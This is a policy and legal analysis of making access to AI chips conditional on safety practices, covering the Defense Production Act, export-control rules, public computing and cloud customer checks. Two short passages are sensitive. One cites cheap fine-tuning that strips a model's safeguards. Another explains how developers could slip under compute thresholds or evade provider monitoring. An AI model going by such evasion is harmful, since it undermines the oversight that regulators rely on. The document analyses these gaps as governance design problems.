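To defend a conditional allocation of accelerators in court, the government would have to show that AI training bears on national defense, that accelerators are scarce, that "conditions" can include safety practices, and that Congress was clear enough on these points.

The act's definition of national defense covers much more than weapons. It includes homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, which can be "physical or cyber-based" (quoted in Mehra, 2025). In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra argued that the government must point to a specific threat and show a concrete link between its order and defense needs. She thought President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which used the act to make developers report their safety tests, relied on vague and speculative harms.

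That objection has lost some of its force since she wrote. Ball and Frazier report in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that Britain's AI Security Institute found Anthropic's Mythos model could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. A program to protect power grids from such attacks fits the definition fairly well. Rozenshtein adds that Biden's order, though Trump has since rescinded it, makes it harder to argue that the DPA doesn't apply to AI at all.

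**Scarcity** is the easiest point to prove while the shortage lasts. Nvidia's outlook in November 2026 implied that it could fill only about 88 percent of the demand for its systems. Mehra wrote that AI "is not in short supply", and pointed to more than $214 billion in revenue, but an industry can sell a great deal and still have too few chips. However, the legal basis would weaken as supply improved. If new factories ended the shortage in 2028, the president could no longer honestly find that accelerators were scarce, however dangerous the models had become.

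Baker describes the allocation clause as "broad, if not breathtaking" and suspects that its breadth has made presidents reluctant to rely on it. He notes that nobody has tested what its "conditions" may include. He suggests that the executive branch ask the Justice Department for an opinion and that Congress clarify the law before a crisis.

The best court precedent is *L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), a rationing case from the Second World War. A heating oil dealer in Washington, D.C., had obtained and delivered large amounts of oil without the required ration coupons. The Office of Price Administration barred it for a set period from receiving oil for resale. The dealer objected that Congress had provided other penalties for breaking the rules and had never authorized this one.

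The Supreme Court upheld the order, with one justice dissenting. Justice William O. Douglas reasoned that the government could take scarce material from a wasteful factory and send it to an efficient one, so it could also keep oil from a dealer that distributed it improperly. But he accepted that officials could not cut off supplies purely as punishment, because only Congress can create penalties.

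The wartime law let the president allocate materials "upon such conditions" as he thought necessary. Congress used the same phrase in the DPA six years after the ruling, and courts often presume that Congress knows how they have interpreted a phrase when it reuses it. Commerce could therefore argue that a developer that lets thieves copy its weights is wasting the defense value of its chips, as the dealer wasted oil. The argument would be strongest if the developer got its chips back as soon as it fixed the problem, because an order that continued after that would look like a punishment.

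*Steuart* doesn't settle the matter, though, because the dealer had broken the rationing rules during a world war, and its offense concerned the same oil it wanted. The more closely a safety condition relates to the chips, the better the case supports it. The last column below is a rough judgment, since no court has ruled on any of these conditions.

| Condition | Connection to the allocated chips | Legal footing |
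|---|---|---|
| Don't resell the chips or let others use them without permission | Concerns the chips themselves | Strong |
| Protect the weights of models trained on them | Protects what the chips produce | Fairly strong if the military relies on the models |
| Test those models for dangerous abilities before release | Concerns how the developer uses what the chips produce | Arguable |
| Test every model the company trains, on any hardware | Reaches chips outside the allocation | Weak |

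Under the major questions doctrine, courts look for clear authorization from Congress on matters of vast economic and political significance, and hesitate to read broad or ambiguous wording as a grant of power. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court more recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

The government has a stronger argument here than it had on tariffs, because Congress clearly meant the DPA to let presidents direct private industry, and "allocate" is an ordinary word for deciding who gets scarce goods. Mehra concedes that the doctrine has less force where the president has independent constitutional powers, as in foreign affairs. An order framed around foreign attacks would therefore be legally safer than one framed around AI risk in general.

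On the other side, a court would ask whether Congress had authorized the president to regulate the safety of AI models, which is a different question from whether he may ration chips. In 1953 Congress deliberately withdrew most of the president's control over civilian markets. By early 2025 members had introduced more than 120 AI bills, according to Mehra, and only a handful had become law. Judges might well conclude that Congress had not yet decided how to regulate AI.

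Courts would probably uphold a temporary order that divided one quarter's supply of accelerators among developers in a cyber-defense program and required them to protect their weights. They would probably strike down a standing rule that barred anyone from training a frontier model without Commerce's approval, even if Commerce called it an allocation. Congress could remove much of this doubt by adding a sentence on AI safety conditions to the renewal bill, which would be a stronger legal basis than any argument from a 1944 case about heating oil.

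### Constitutional objections

Baker expected at least six kinds of legal challenge to new uses of the DPA for AI. One would argue that the government has gone beyond national defense, and another that it has not followed the act and its regulations. Three would rely on the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments. The sixth would argue that the power has lapsed through disuse. American courts rarely accept that argument, and FEMA's mask order weakens it further.

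The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, but a developer waiting for chips would probably get nothing. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel mill's entire output during the First World War, and a customer lost a valuable contract for steel plate. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it, so it owed the customer nothing. A developer whose own cluster sat idle under a directive would have a stronger claim, because it would already own the chips.

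The Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, would matter if the condition let inspectors into a developer's systems. The government would argue that the developer had agreed to inspections in return for chips. But a judge might doubt that the agreement was voluntary if the developer couldn't get chips anywhere else. Courts sometimes refuse to let the government make people give up a constitutional right for a benefit, especially when the right has little to do with the benefit. This is another reason to use only conditions that are closely related to the chips.

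Free speech is the least predictable objection. Rozenshtein says it is unsettled whether a company exercises First Amendment rights when it trains a model. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic choices are protected expression, though several justices were skeptical about how far that protection extends. A rule that delayed a model's release until officials approved its answers would be much more vulnerable than a rule on guarding weights against theft, which would hardly affect expression.

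### Whether the act can restrict as well as produce

Critics object more fundamentally that Congress wrote the DPA to get things made. Mehra argues that the act's text and history point to supply shortages and tangible needs, and that testing and reporting duties slow American developers while the country is competing with China. Ball and Frazier reviewed the act in May 2026, when the Trump administration was considering mandatory checks on frontier models, and found no clear basis for such checks. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. He mainly criticizes subsidies, but a safety condition on chips would extend the trend he describes.

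When critics of Biden's order argued that the act is about production and not restriction, Bullock and colleagues called the claim "legally dubious." They seem clearly right about allocation. The act's statement of policy includes diverting materials from ordinary use to defense, which necessarily restricts someone's use of them. FEMA restricted mask exports, and wartime officials restricted much more.

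The critics can also argue more narrowly that a safety condition would change how companies train models without increasing the supply of anything, and this is harder to answer. When FEMA stopped a shipment of masks, American hospitals could get more masks. But if every developer accepts a safety condition, the same developers get the same chips, and the military gets no more than before. For the condition to fit the act, the government would have to describe the product it needs as secure, tested models and show that the condition yields more of them.

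Mehra's own proposals leave some room for safety conditions. Her examples of lawful orders include requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which is close to a testing condition. Her disagreement with a safety scheme is therefore partly about which dangers it should cover, and she would certainly reject conditions aimed at bias or job losses.

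Neither Mehra nor Ball and Frazier discuss the allocation clause. She was writing about reporting duties, and they summarize the relevant part of the act as a power to make companies prioritize and accept contracts. Ball and Frazier were also considering compulsory vetting, whereas a developer could in theory refuse an allocation and its conditions. In practice the difference may be small, because a developer that can't train a competitive model without the chips will see a condition on them as an order.

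### The threat against Anthropic

The clearest recent test of these powers was a threat to use them to reduce safeguards. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. A month later, on February 24, 2026, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

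Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the government might have made. One was for Anthropic to supply Claude, unchanged, without the contractual limits. The government would argue that this was the same product on different terms, which the allocation clause lets the president set. Anthropic would reply that the limits were part of its service and that it sold no version without them. Under DPAS, a company may normally refuse to supply something it doesn't sell, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks neither side was certain to win, but that the clause's broad wording arguably favored the government.

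The government could also have ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, which looks much more like demanding a new product. Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. The FBI relied on a much vaguer law, so the Pentagon's position would have been stronger, but judges might still have been reluctant to make a company build something contrary to its own principles.

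If the DPA's phrase "upon such conditions" lets Commerce require a developer to test its models before it gets chips, a later administration could use the same words to require a developer to drop its limits on military use. The major questions doctrine and the First Amendment would constrain both requirements. A court that read the clause narrowly to protect Anthropic would also weaken the safety scheme. Supporters of the scheme would be safer with a law that named the permitted conditions than with a broad reading of the DPA.

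The Pentagon eventually designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so no court ruled on the DPA threat. But an official may not need to win in court. Refusing a DPA order can be a crime, so a company would most likely comply under protest and ask a judge to block the order within days. Many companies would rather negotiate. Baker makes the same point about the pandemic, when the Biden administration got much of what it wanted by consulting manufacturers who knew it could invoke the act. In November 2026, Pentagon leaders reportedly discussed using the act to influence who ran Nvidia.

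## Export licenses, public computing and voluntary agreements

Officials have barely tested the DPA's allocation power, and attaching a safety condition would extend it further. There are other ways to make access to compute conditional. The Commerce Department already denies export licenses for chips when foreign buyers don't meet its terms. Federal agencies can attach conditions to the computers, land and contracts they offer companies. Companies can also agree on a common rule themselves, with some protection from antitrust suits if the government approves it first.

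### Chips in exchange for security

In October 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began offering general approval in advance to foreign data centers that met strict standards for physical security and cybersecurity, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains. American suppliers would no longer need a separate license for each shipment to an approved data center.

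In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) built a worldwide system on this idea. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the diffusion rule, required a license to export advanced accelerators to any country, with exceptions. Companies based in the United States or in 18 allies and partners, such as Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy without a license if they certified, among other things, that they wouldn't rent outsiders enough compute to train the most advanced closed models. BIS would normally refuse licenses for buyers from China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and it limited how much everyone else could buy.

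BIS set these limits in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

| Who the limit covered | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer in a year, without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All buyers with ordinary licenses in one country, through 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
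| One validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One validated company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

To become validated, a company had to pass a review by several agencies and accept security duties. By 2027, a validated company could install over six times as many accelerators in a country as all the buyers there with ordinary licenses combined. A government could also double its country's limit by promising to protect the chips. Sellers using the exception for small buyers also had to notify BIS of shipments totaling more than about 200 H100s.

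The rule was probably the most developed attempt so far to give companies more compute in return for better practices. The practices it required were mainly meant to prevent theft and diversion, and it did little to make developers test their models. But BIS set the limits to keep validated companies' clusters about 12 months behind the size needed for the most advanced models. It hoped this would leave time to develop safety measures before the largest clusters spread around the world.

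Exporters were due to comply with the limits from May 15, 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody ever had to comply. The rule therefore provides a detailed design but no evidence about how many companies would have accepted the bargain.

In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that an older restriction still applies, under which companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country need a license for advanced chips wherever they operate. Data centers that had already received such chips without a license could keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

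### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that couldn't import accelerators could still rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows this gap. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

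A seller now needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies based in embargoed countries. This applies to data centers anywhere, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), although Johnson described it as a restriction on data centers in embargoed countries. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several linked sites. The rule also covers a data center that takes on such customers after it has received its chips.

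Data centers that already serve these customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS is using access to future chips to influence how companies use the chips they already have. A safety scheme could do the same by denying new accelerators to a cloud provider that kept renting its installed ones to a careless developer. The threat would be weak against a provider that didn't plan to expand, but most are expanding as fast as they can get chips.

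The rule also requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Qualifying US-based companies are exempt, though sellers must report those shipments. The rule formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, its limits by country and its larger allowances for validated companies. As a result, a buyer's access to chips now depends more on its nationality and customers than on how well it protects the chips.

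### American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks proposed in 2025, would have used export law to give American customers priority for advanced chips. Before selling these chips to China or another country of concern, a company would have had to certify that it had offered them to American customers first and had no backlog of American orders. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defense bill that October. Nvidia opposed it, saying the company never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. Congress left the measure out of the final bill in December, and it does not seem to have become law since.

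BIS adopted much of the idea on its own authority a month later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for exports to China of Nvidia's H200, an older accelerator, and chips of similar or lower performance. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such licenses. It now considers each application on its merits if the seller certifies that:

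- the exports won't delay any order from a customer in the United States or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American users;
- the recipient will check its customers and keep out unauthorized remote users; and
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance.

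If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American users, for example, it could send at most 200,000 to China and Macau. The promise about delays is harder to check. An H200 needs scarce memory and packaging that Nvidia might otherwise use for its newer chips, and BIS lets sellers take "normal lead times" into account, which could excuse long delays.

This rule shows that the government can make an exporter put one group of customers ahead of another without using the DPA. But it favors customers by nationality, so American developers get the same protection whatever their safety practices.

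The laboratory test may be the more useful precedent. BIS requires that the laboratory have no financial interest in the sale and that it, not the seller, pick the samples. A safety condition could include both requirements.

### A license that depends on safety

BIS could try to go further and make a license depend on how the buyer trains or runs its models. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes one such bargain. He focuses mainly on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. He argues that if governments simply restrict access, users will move to unsupervised systems and foreign suppliers. He would rather spread the technology widely and build checks into the hardware.

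Under his approach, a chip would produce verifiable evidence of what it was running, a process called attestation. Chips could limit how much computing anyone did without attestation. An international body would oversee the system, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities. If export licenses used this approach, a country could import more accelerators if it accepted ones with these checks.

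The advantage is that the condition would last as long as the chip. An ordinary license gives BIS most of its leverage before delivery, whereas attestation could reveal a forbidden training run two years after delivery. But most accelerators already in use lack such mechanisms, and Gomes acknowledges that older hardware is a problem. A country could also refuse the bargain if another supplier offered good enough chips without the checks.

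A limit on large unverified jobs would also fail to stop small jobs that remove a model's safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers did this to a commercial model by training it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. Checks in the chip are therefore better suited to enforcing a condition on frontier training than to preventing the misuse of open-weight models, which is the problem Gomes sets out to solve.

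Even a well-designed export condition would miss most frontier training. Export law covers goods that leave the country and their later transfers abroad, so it doesn't cover Nvidia's sale of accelerators to a data center in Texas. Gomes cites Epoch AI data that put about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States.

BIS has some indirect ways to reach American developers. Bullock and colleagues point out that "export" legally includes showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, and BIS could restrict what those employees see unless the company met certain terms. But the rules generally exempt published information, and in the 1990s courts struck down export rules on publishing encryption software as violations of free speech. BIS could also demand safe practices at home in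 exchange for a license to build a cluster abroad, though a developer could avoid that by building in the United States.

Bullock and colleagues suggest another route, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate dealings with foreigners during an emergency that comes largely from abroad. He might require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions overseas. This could affect nearly every frontier developer, since they all want foreign customers. However, the law exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether these include model weights. The Supreme Court's ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs, which rested on the same law, may also make judges wary of a new use.

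### Public research computers

A government needs no special legal power to set conditions on the use of computers it owns, but frontier developers rarely need those computers.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. American researchers and teachers apply for free computing time by describing their projects. The pilot's early calls for proposals favored work on safe and trustworthy AI. In *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, Dodge (2024) wrote that the pilot appeared to rely on private clouds by September 2024. Companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft took part. The government has little leverage over these companies if it relies on them for computing power.

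Britain owns more of its hardware. Its AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia accelerators, and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. Researchers apply for time on them. In 2023 the British government promised its Frontier AI Taskforce priority access to the resource. The Taskforce, now the AI Security Institute, tests models for dangerous abilities. This is priority allocation for safety on a small scale, but it helps the government's own testers and puts no pressure on developers.

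The European Union offers time on its supercomputers through centers called AI Factories, free of charge for startups and small companies. EU leaders have presented the program as support for responsible AI. A fast application route gives a company up to 50,000 GPU-hours. If each GPU performs about as well as an H100 in a typical training run, that is roughly 7 × 10^22 operations, about 1/1,400 of a 10^26 compute threshold. A startup might accept quite demanding safety conditions in exchange for this much compute, but it couldn't train a frontier model with it.

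### Federal land and federal money

Frontier developers have much more use for land with a power supply. On January 14, 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three federal sites where companies could build data centers for frontier AI. The companies would have to pay for construction, bring enough clean power, meet security standards and evaluate the national security implications of the models they developed there.

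That last term is fully a safety condition because it covers the models as well as the chips. The offer was attractive because developers faced a long wait for sites with power. But President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, apparently before any company had signed a lease under it. His replacement order kept the plan to use federal land for data centers but did not require developers to evaluate their models. Even under Biden's order, a developer could have avoided the condition by building on private land.

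The government can also attach terms to its funding and purchases. Title III of the DPA lets it subsidize, lend to or buy from companies to expand industries that matter for defense. During the pandemic the Defense Department used Title III to award $133 million for mask production. In 2023 Biden authorized its use for circuit boards and advanced chip packaging. Bullock and colleagues suggest that such contracts include terms to help the government track or license AI hardware and training. They also think courts would probably uphold an order requiring safety terms in all federal AI contracts, because the president has wide discretion over purchasing.

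A company can escape these terms by turning down the money. Bullock and colleagues propose to close part of this gap by forbidding contractors to do business with companies that break some or all of the conditions. The ban resembles the pledges that the War Industries Board obtained from dealers in 1918. Bullock and colleagues call the AI version novel and aggressive but think it would probably survive in court. A chip designer with federal contracts could have to choose between the government and a large commercial customer.

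Title III has too little money to force that choice by itself. The law caps the DPA Fund, which pays for these projects, at $750 million, not counting the current year's appropriations. Nvidia's data center business brings in more than $750 million in revenue a day at its autumn 2026 rate.

### Dodge's public cloud

Dodge's plan would have the government buy accelerators and run its own cloud. Title III would provide the authority to buy them, the DPA Fund would pay, and a priority order would move the government ahead of other buyers. The president would first have to find that:

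- accelerators are essential to national defense;
- the market wouldn't supply enough without government action; and
- buying them under Title III is the most practical and cost-effective way to meet the need.

Congress would normally have to approve any purchase above $50 million. The president can waive this requirement in a national emergency or to prevent a critical shortfall, and Dodge notes that presidents often do.

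Dodge wanted to weaken a few large companies' hold on cloud computing and give researchers an alternative. He did not propose a safety condition, but an agency running this cloud would allocate computing power and could require tests or security measures from its users. That requirement would have a firmer legal basis than a condition on Nvidia's sales, because the agency would own the chips.

Dodge gives $30,000 as the top price of an H100. At that price, $50 million buys about 1,700 chips and $750 million buys 25,000. The real numbers would be lower, because the money would also have to cover servers, buildings and power. The table compares these chip counts with Colossus 1, the site Anthropic rents (about 300,000 H100s). The conversions for newer chips are approximate.

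| Public system | Accelerators | Computing power compared with Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dodge's cloud, up to the $50 million limit | 1,700 | Under 1% |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | 2% |
| JUPITER, the EU's largest AI supercomputer, in Germany | About 24,000 | 8% |
| Dodge's cloud, using the whole $750 million | 25,000 | 8% |
| One planned EU "AI gigafactory" | About 100,000 | At least a third |
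| Solstice, which the US Energy Department announced in 2025 | 100,000 | About 80% |

Colossus 1 provides only part of the compute Anthropic uses, so a frontier developer would lose little by forgoing the smaller systems. Those systems could still matter to startups and to safety researchers outside the big companies. Solstice and the gigafactories are large enough to interest a frontier developer, but the governments behind them mainly want more scientific research and stronger domestic industries. Strict conditions might drive away the users those governments hope to attract.

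### Agreements with an antitrust defense

Chip sellers could also adopt a safety condition without any order, but one seller acting alone could lose business to a competitor, and several acting together could break antitrust law. Section 708 of the DPA offers a way around this problem:

1. The government finds that conditions may directly threaten national defense, and an agency consults the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission.
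2. Companies draft an agreement at meetings that the agency calls and chairs. Antitrust officials attend, and the agency keeps a transcript.
3. The agency certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve its purpose.
4. The agency publishes the agreement, which lasts up to five years unless the government renews it. Antitrust officials monitor how the companies carry it out.

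A company that follows the agreement then has a defense against antitrust suits. It can also have a defense against some breach-of-contract claims if it acted during an emergency, which would help a chip seller that had to delay an existing order. Section 708 would remain in force even if the DPA's priority and allocation powers lapsed.

FEMA used the procedure during the pandemic. It began meeting with companies in May 2020 and completed an agreement on medical supplies in August. In December it adopted a plan under that agreement for making, allocating and distributing protective equipment, too late for the first and worst shortage of masks. The Justice Department had acted faster, sending a letter in April that told five medical distributors it did not intend to challenge their work with FEMA. But such a letter doesn't stop private companies or customers from suing.

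The older Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement comes closer to the exchange a safety scheme needs. Shipping companies promise part of their capacity to the military in a crisis, and in return they get priority when the Defense Department awards peacetime cargo contracts.

For AI, Bullock and colleagues suggest that section 708 could cover shared safety standards and even agreements to pause training or limit its growth. It could also cover an allocation rule in which Nvidia, AMD and the large cloud providers might agree that, whenever accelerators were short, they would first serve developers that had passed an outside safety test. They would lose little revenue in the short run, because during a shortage other customers would buy whatever developers that hadn't passed didn't get.

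The agreement would bind only the companies that joined. Suppose sellers with 80 percent of the supply join and one with 20 percent stays out. A careless developer that needs 10 percent of the supply could buy all of that from the outsider. The customers it displaced could buy from the other sellers, so the developer might lose little more than the cost of switching chips. Nvidia's participation would therefore matter far more than any other company's.

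The attorney general's finding could be another obstacle, because a critic could argue that the government should set the rule itself through rated orders or licenses, without letting competitors coordinate. The biggest developers might also help write the safety test and make it too expensive for smaller rivals. Publishing drafts and having antitrust officials attend the meetings would reduce this risk, but those officials would need technical help to judge whether an expensive test was necessary.

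### The September 2026 antitrust suit

Companies already face legal risk for steps much smaller than a shared allocation rule. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

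The subscribers have to show that the companies agreed on something, and similar public statements are usually weak evidence of an agreement. A shared allocation rule would be much easier to challenge in court, because the agreement would be in writing and the developer with the lowest priority could show which chips it didn't get. Without section 708, the sellers would have to persuade a court that the safety benefits outweighed the harm to competition, and American courts have often refused to accept safety as a justification for restricting competition.

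Section 708 would not have prevented the September suit. It protects companies only for what they do while developing or carrying out an agreement under its procedure, and they must prove in court that they qualify. The voluntary commitments that AI companies signed at the White House later that month would not give them this protection unless the government also put the commitments through that procedure.

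In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies that want to share test results, but it probably wouldn't be enough for sellers that jointly refuse to serve a developer whose business is worth billions of dollars a year, because that developer could still sue.

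## Customer checks at cloud providers

If the government ordered every cloud provider to check its customers, the providers wouldn't have to agree on a rule among themselves and risk an antitrust suit. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules already require banks to find out who is opening an account and on whose behalf. A KYC rule for compute would also require providers to ask what a customer planned to train and whether the customer met the safety condition. If a developer broke the condition during a training run, the provider could cut off its access to compute.

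The idea of customer checks goes back to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). It proposed that the US government set a compute threshold and adjust it over time, so that the checks would apply only to developers of high-risk frontier models. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would need staff who could run the scheme with industry, and it would have to persuade other countries to join. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposed that providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and act against those that break the rules. An allocator that wanted to favor careful developers when rationing scarce chips would need the same checks, though neither paper is about rationing.

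### From application to decision

If a developer asked a provider for 30,000 H100s for 100 days, the provider would verify the company's identity and try to identify the people who own or control it. It would then estimate whether the rental was big enough to train a model above the threshold, say 10^26 operations. If the rental was too small for that, the developer would get the chips on ordinary terms.

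If the rental was big enough, the provider would ask for proof that the developer met the safety condition, such as a certificate from an outside tester. A developer with a certificate would go ahead of other customers. One whose test was still under way would wait, and one that refused the test would get no chips for a run of that size. The provider would report its decision to the government, so officials could warn other providers if the developer tried again elsewhere.

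Cloud providers cannot judge the quality of a safety test, such as one that checks whether a model helps with biological weapons. They can check that a certificate is genuine and names the right company and model, so the check is only as reliable as whoever issues the certificates.

### Counting the operations

To compare a rental with the threshold, the provider multiplies four numbers:

total operations = accelerators × seconds × peak operations per second × utilization

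Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run actually achieves. With 16-bit numbers, an H100's peak is about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent utilization over a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, the developer's total is:

30,000 × (8.64 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

That is just over the threshold. The provider knows the number of chips and hours from its own bills, and it can look up the peak speed. But utilization and the number format depend on the customer's software, and modest changes in them can bring the total below the threshold.

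| Number format | Utilization | Total operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 35% | 0.91 × 10^26 | No |
| 16-bit | 40% | 1.04 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 16-bit | 50% | 1.30 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 8-bit, about twice as fast | 40% | 2.07 × 10^26 | Yes |

The provider could avoid arguing about how much computation a customer has done by assuming the most that the rented chips could do. Even with 8-bit numbers and perfect utilization, a customer needs about 14 million H100-hours to reach 10^26 operations. At an assumed $3 an hour, that costs about $42 million. The provider could exempt everyone who rents fewer hours than that, which would be nearly all of its customers, and keep a running total for the rest. The total would not include anything a customer rented from another provider.

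### What a provider can see

These checks don't require reading the customer's data. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can tell what type of job a customer is running and how much compute it has used from non-confidential information, most of which they already have.

A large training run has a recognizable pattern. Thousands of accelerators run in sync day and night for weeks, exchanging results every few seconds. They regularly save copies of the model to storage and send little data outside. Inference for the public usually runs on many small groups of chips that exchange little data with one another, and the load rises and falls with users' waking hours. Power meters, network traffic and billing records show most of this without revealing the training text.

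Newer training methods blur the difference between training and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer trains it to produce more of the ones that score well. Making the attempts is inference, even though the whole job is training. A developer may also run a finished model with no public users, just to write training data for the next one. A rule that covered only training would lead to many disputes about which jobs counted. Counting every operation a frontier developer rents would be cruder but would cause far fewer disputes.

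There is little public evidence on how accurately providers could classify jobs when a customer wants to mislead them. In 2022, researchers at MIT released labeled logs from their Supercloud computing cluster so that others could practice recognizing jobs from processor and memory use. But users of a university cluster have no reason to disguise their work.

Even a good classifier would raise many false alarms, because frontier training runs are rare. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 large jobs in a year, and 20 are frontier training runs. If its software catches 95 percent of the training runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other jobs, it will flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs. Staff could easily phone all 68 customers to ask what they were doing, but cutting them all off automatically would hurt far more innocent customers than careless ones.

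Providers see least of a customer's work when they rent out whole servers, as they often do for big AI customers. The customer then installs its own software, and the provider may have no monitoring program on the machines. The provider still has power, network and billing data, which is enough to count operations roughly but not always to tell what kind of job it was.

### American rules on cloud customers

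The American rules began as a measure against foreign hackers, who were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could identify them. On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American providers verify their foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

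The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) proposed that American cloud providers check their customers' identities. Providers would have had to record each customer's name, address, contact details, source of payment and IP addresses. They would have had to verify the identities of only foreign customers and foreign owners, using any method that gave them a reasonable belief about who these people were. If a check failed, the provider could have refused the account or monitored it more closely while trying again to verify the customer. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to run their own checks.

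The proposal counted people as owners if they held at least 25 percent of the customer or had substantial control over it. If five partners held 20 percent each, none would meet the 25 percent threshold, so the provider would have to work out which of them had substantial control.

Commerce could also have banned or imposed conditions on certain foreign customers' accounts after finding a pattern of malicious cyber activity. This would have been conditional access to compute, but on the grounds of hacking rather than unsafe training.

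Critics doubted that the checks would work and worried about the cost. Commerce received 21 comments when it first asked for views in 2021. Some expected skilled hackers to get around any identity check, and some warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, called the 2024 version "potentially burdensome" and noted how broadly it defined cloud services. The definition included proxy services and the systems that look up web addresses, which have nothing to do with training AI.

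The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was still a proposal in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the proposed reports on foreign AI training. He did not revoke his own 2021 order that day, so Commerce could still have required the identity checks.

Instead, Commerce has put customer checks into its export rules. Under the January 2026 rule on selling H200s to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires an exporter to describe how the buyer screens its customers. The exporter must also list any remote users who are based in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the weights of models trained on them won't go to undisclosed users without approval. This requirement is probably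 the closest American law comes to a safety condition that works through a cloud provider, since it covers the model's weights as well as the chips.

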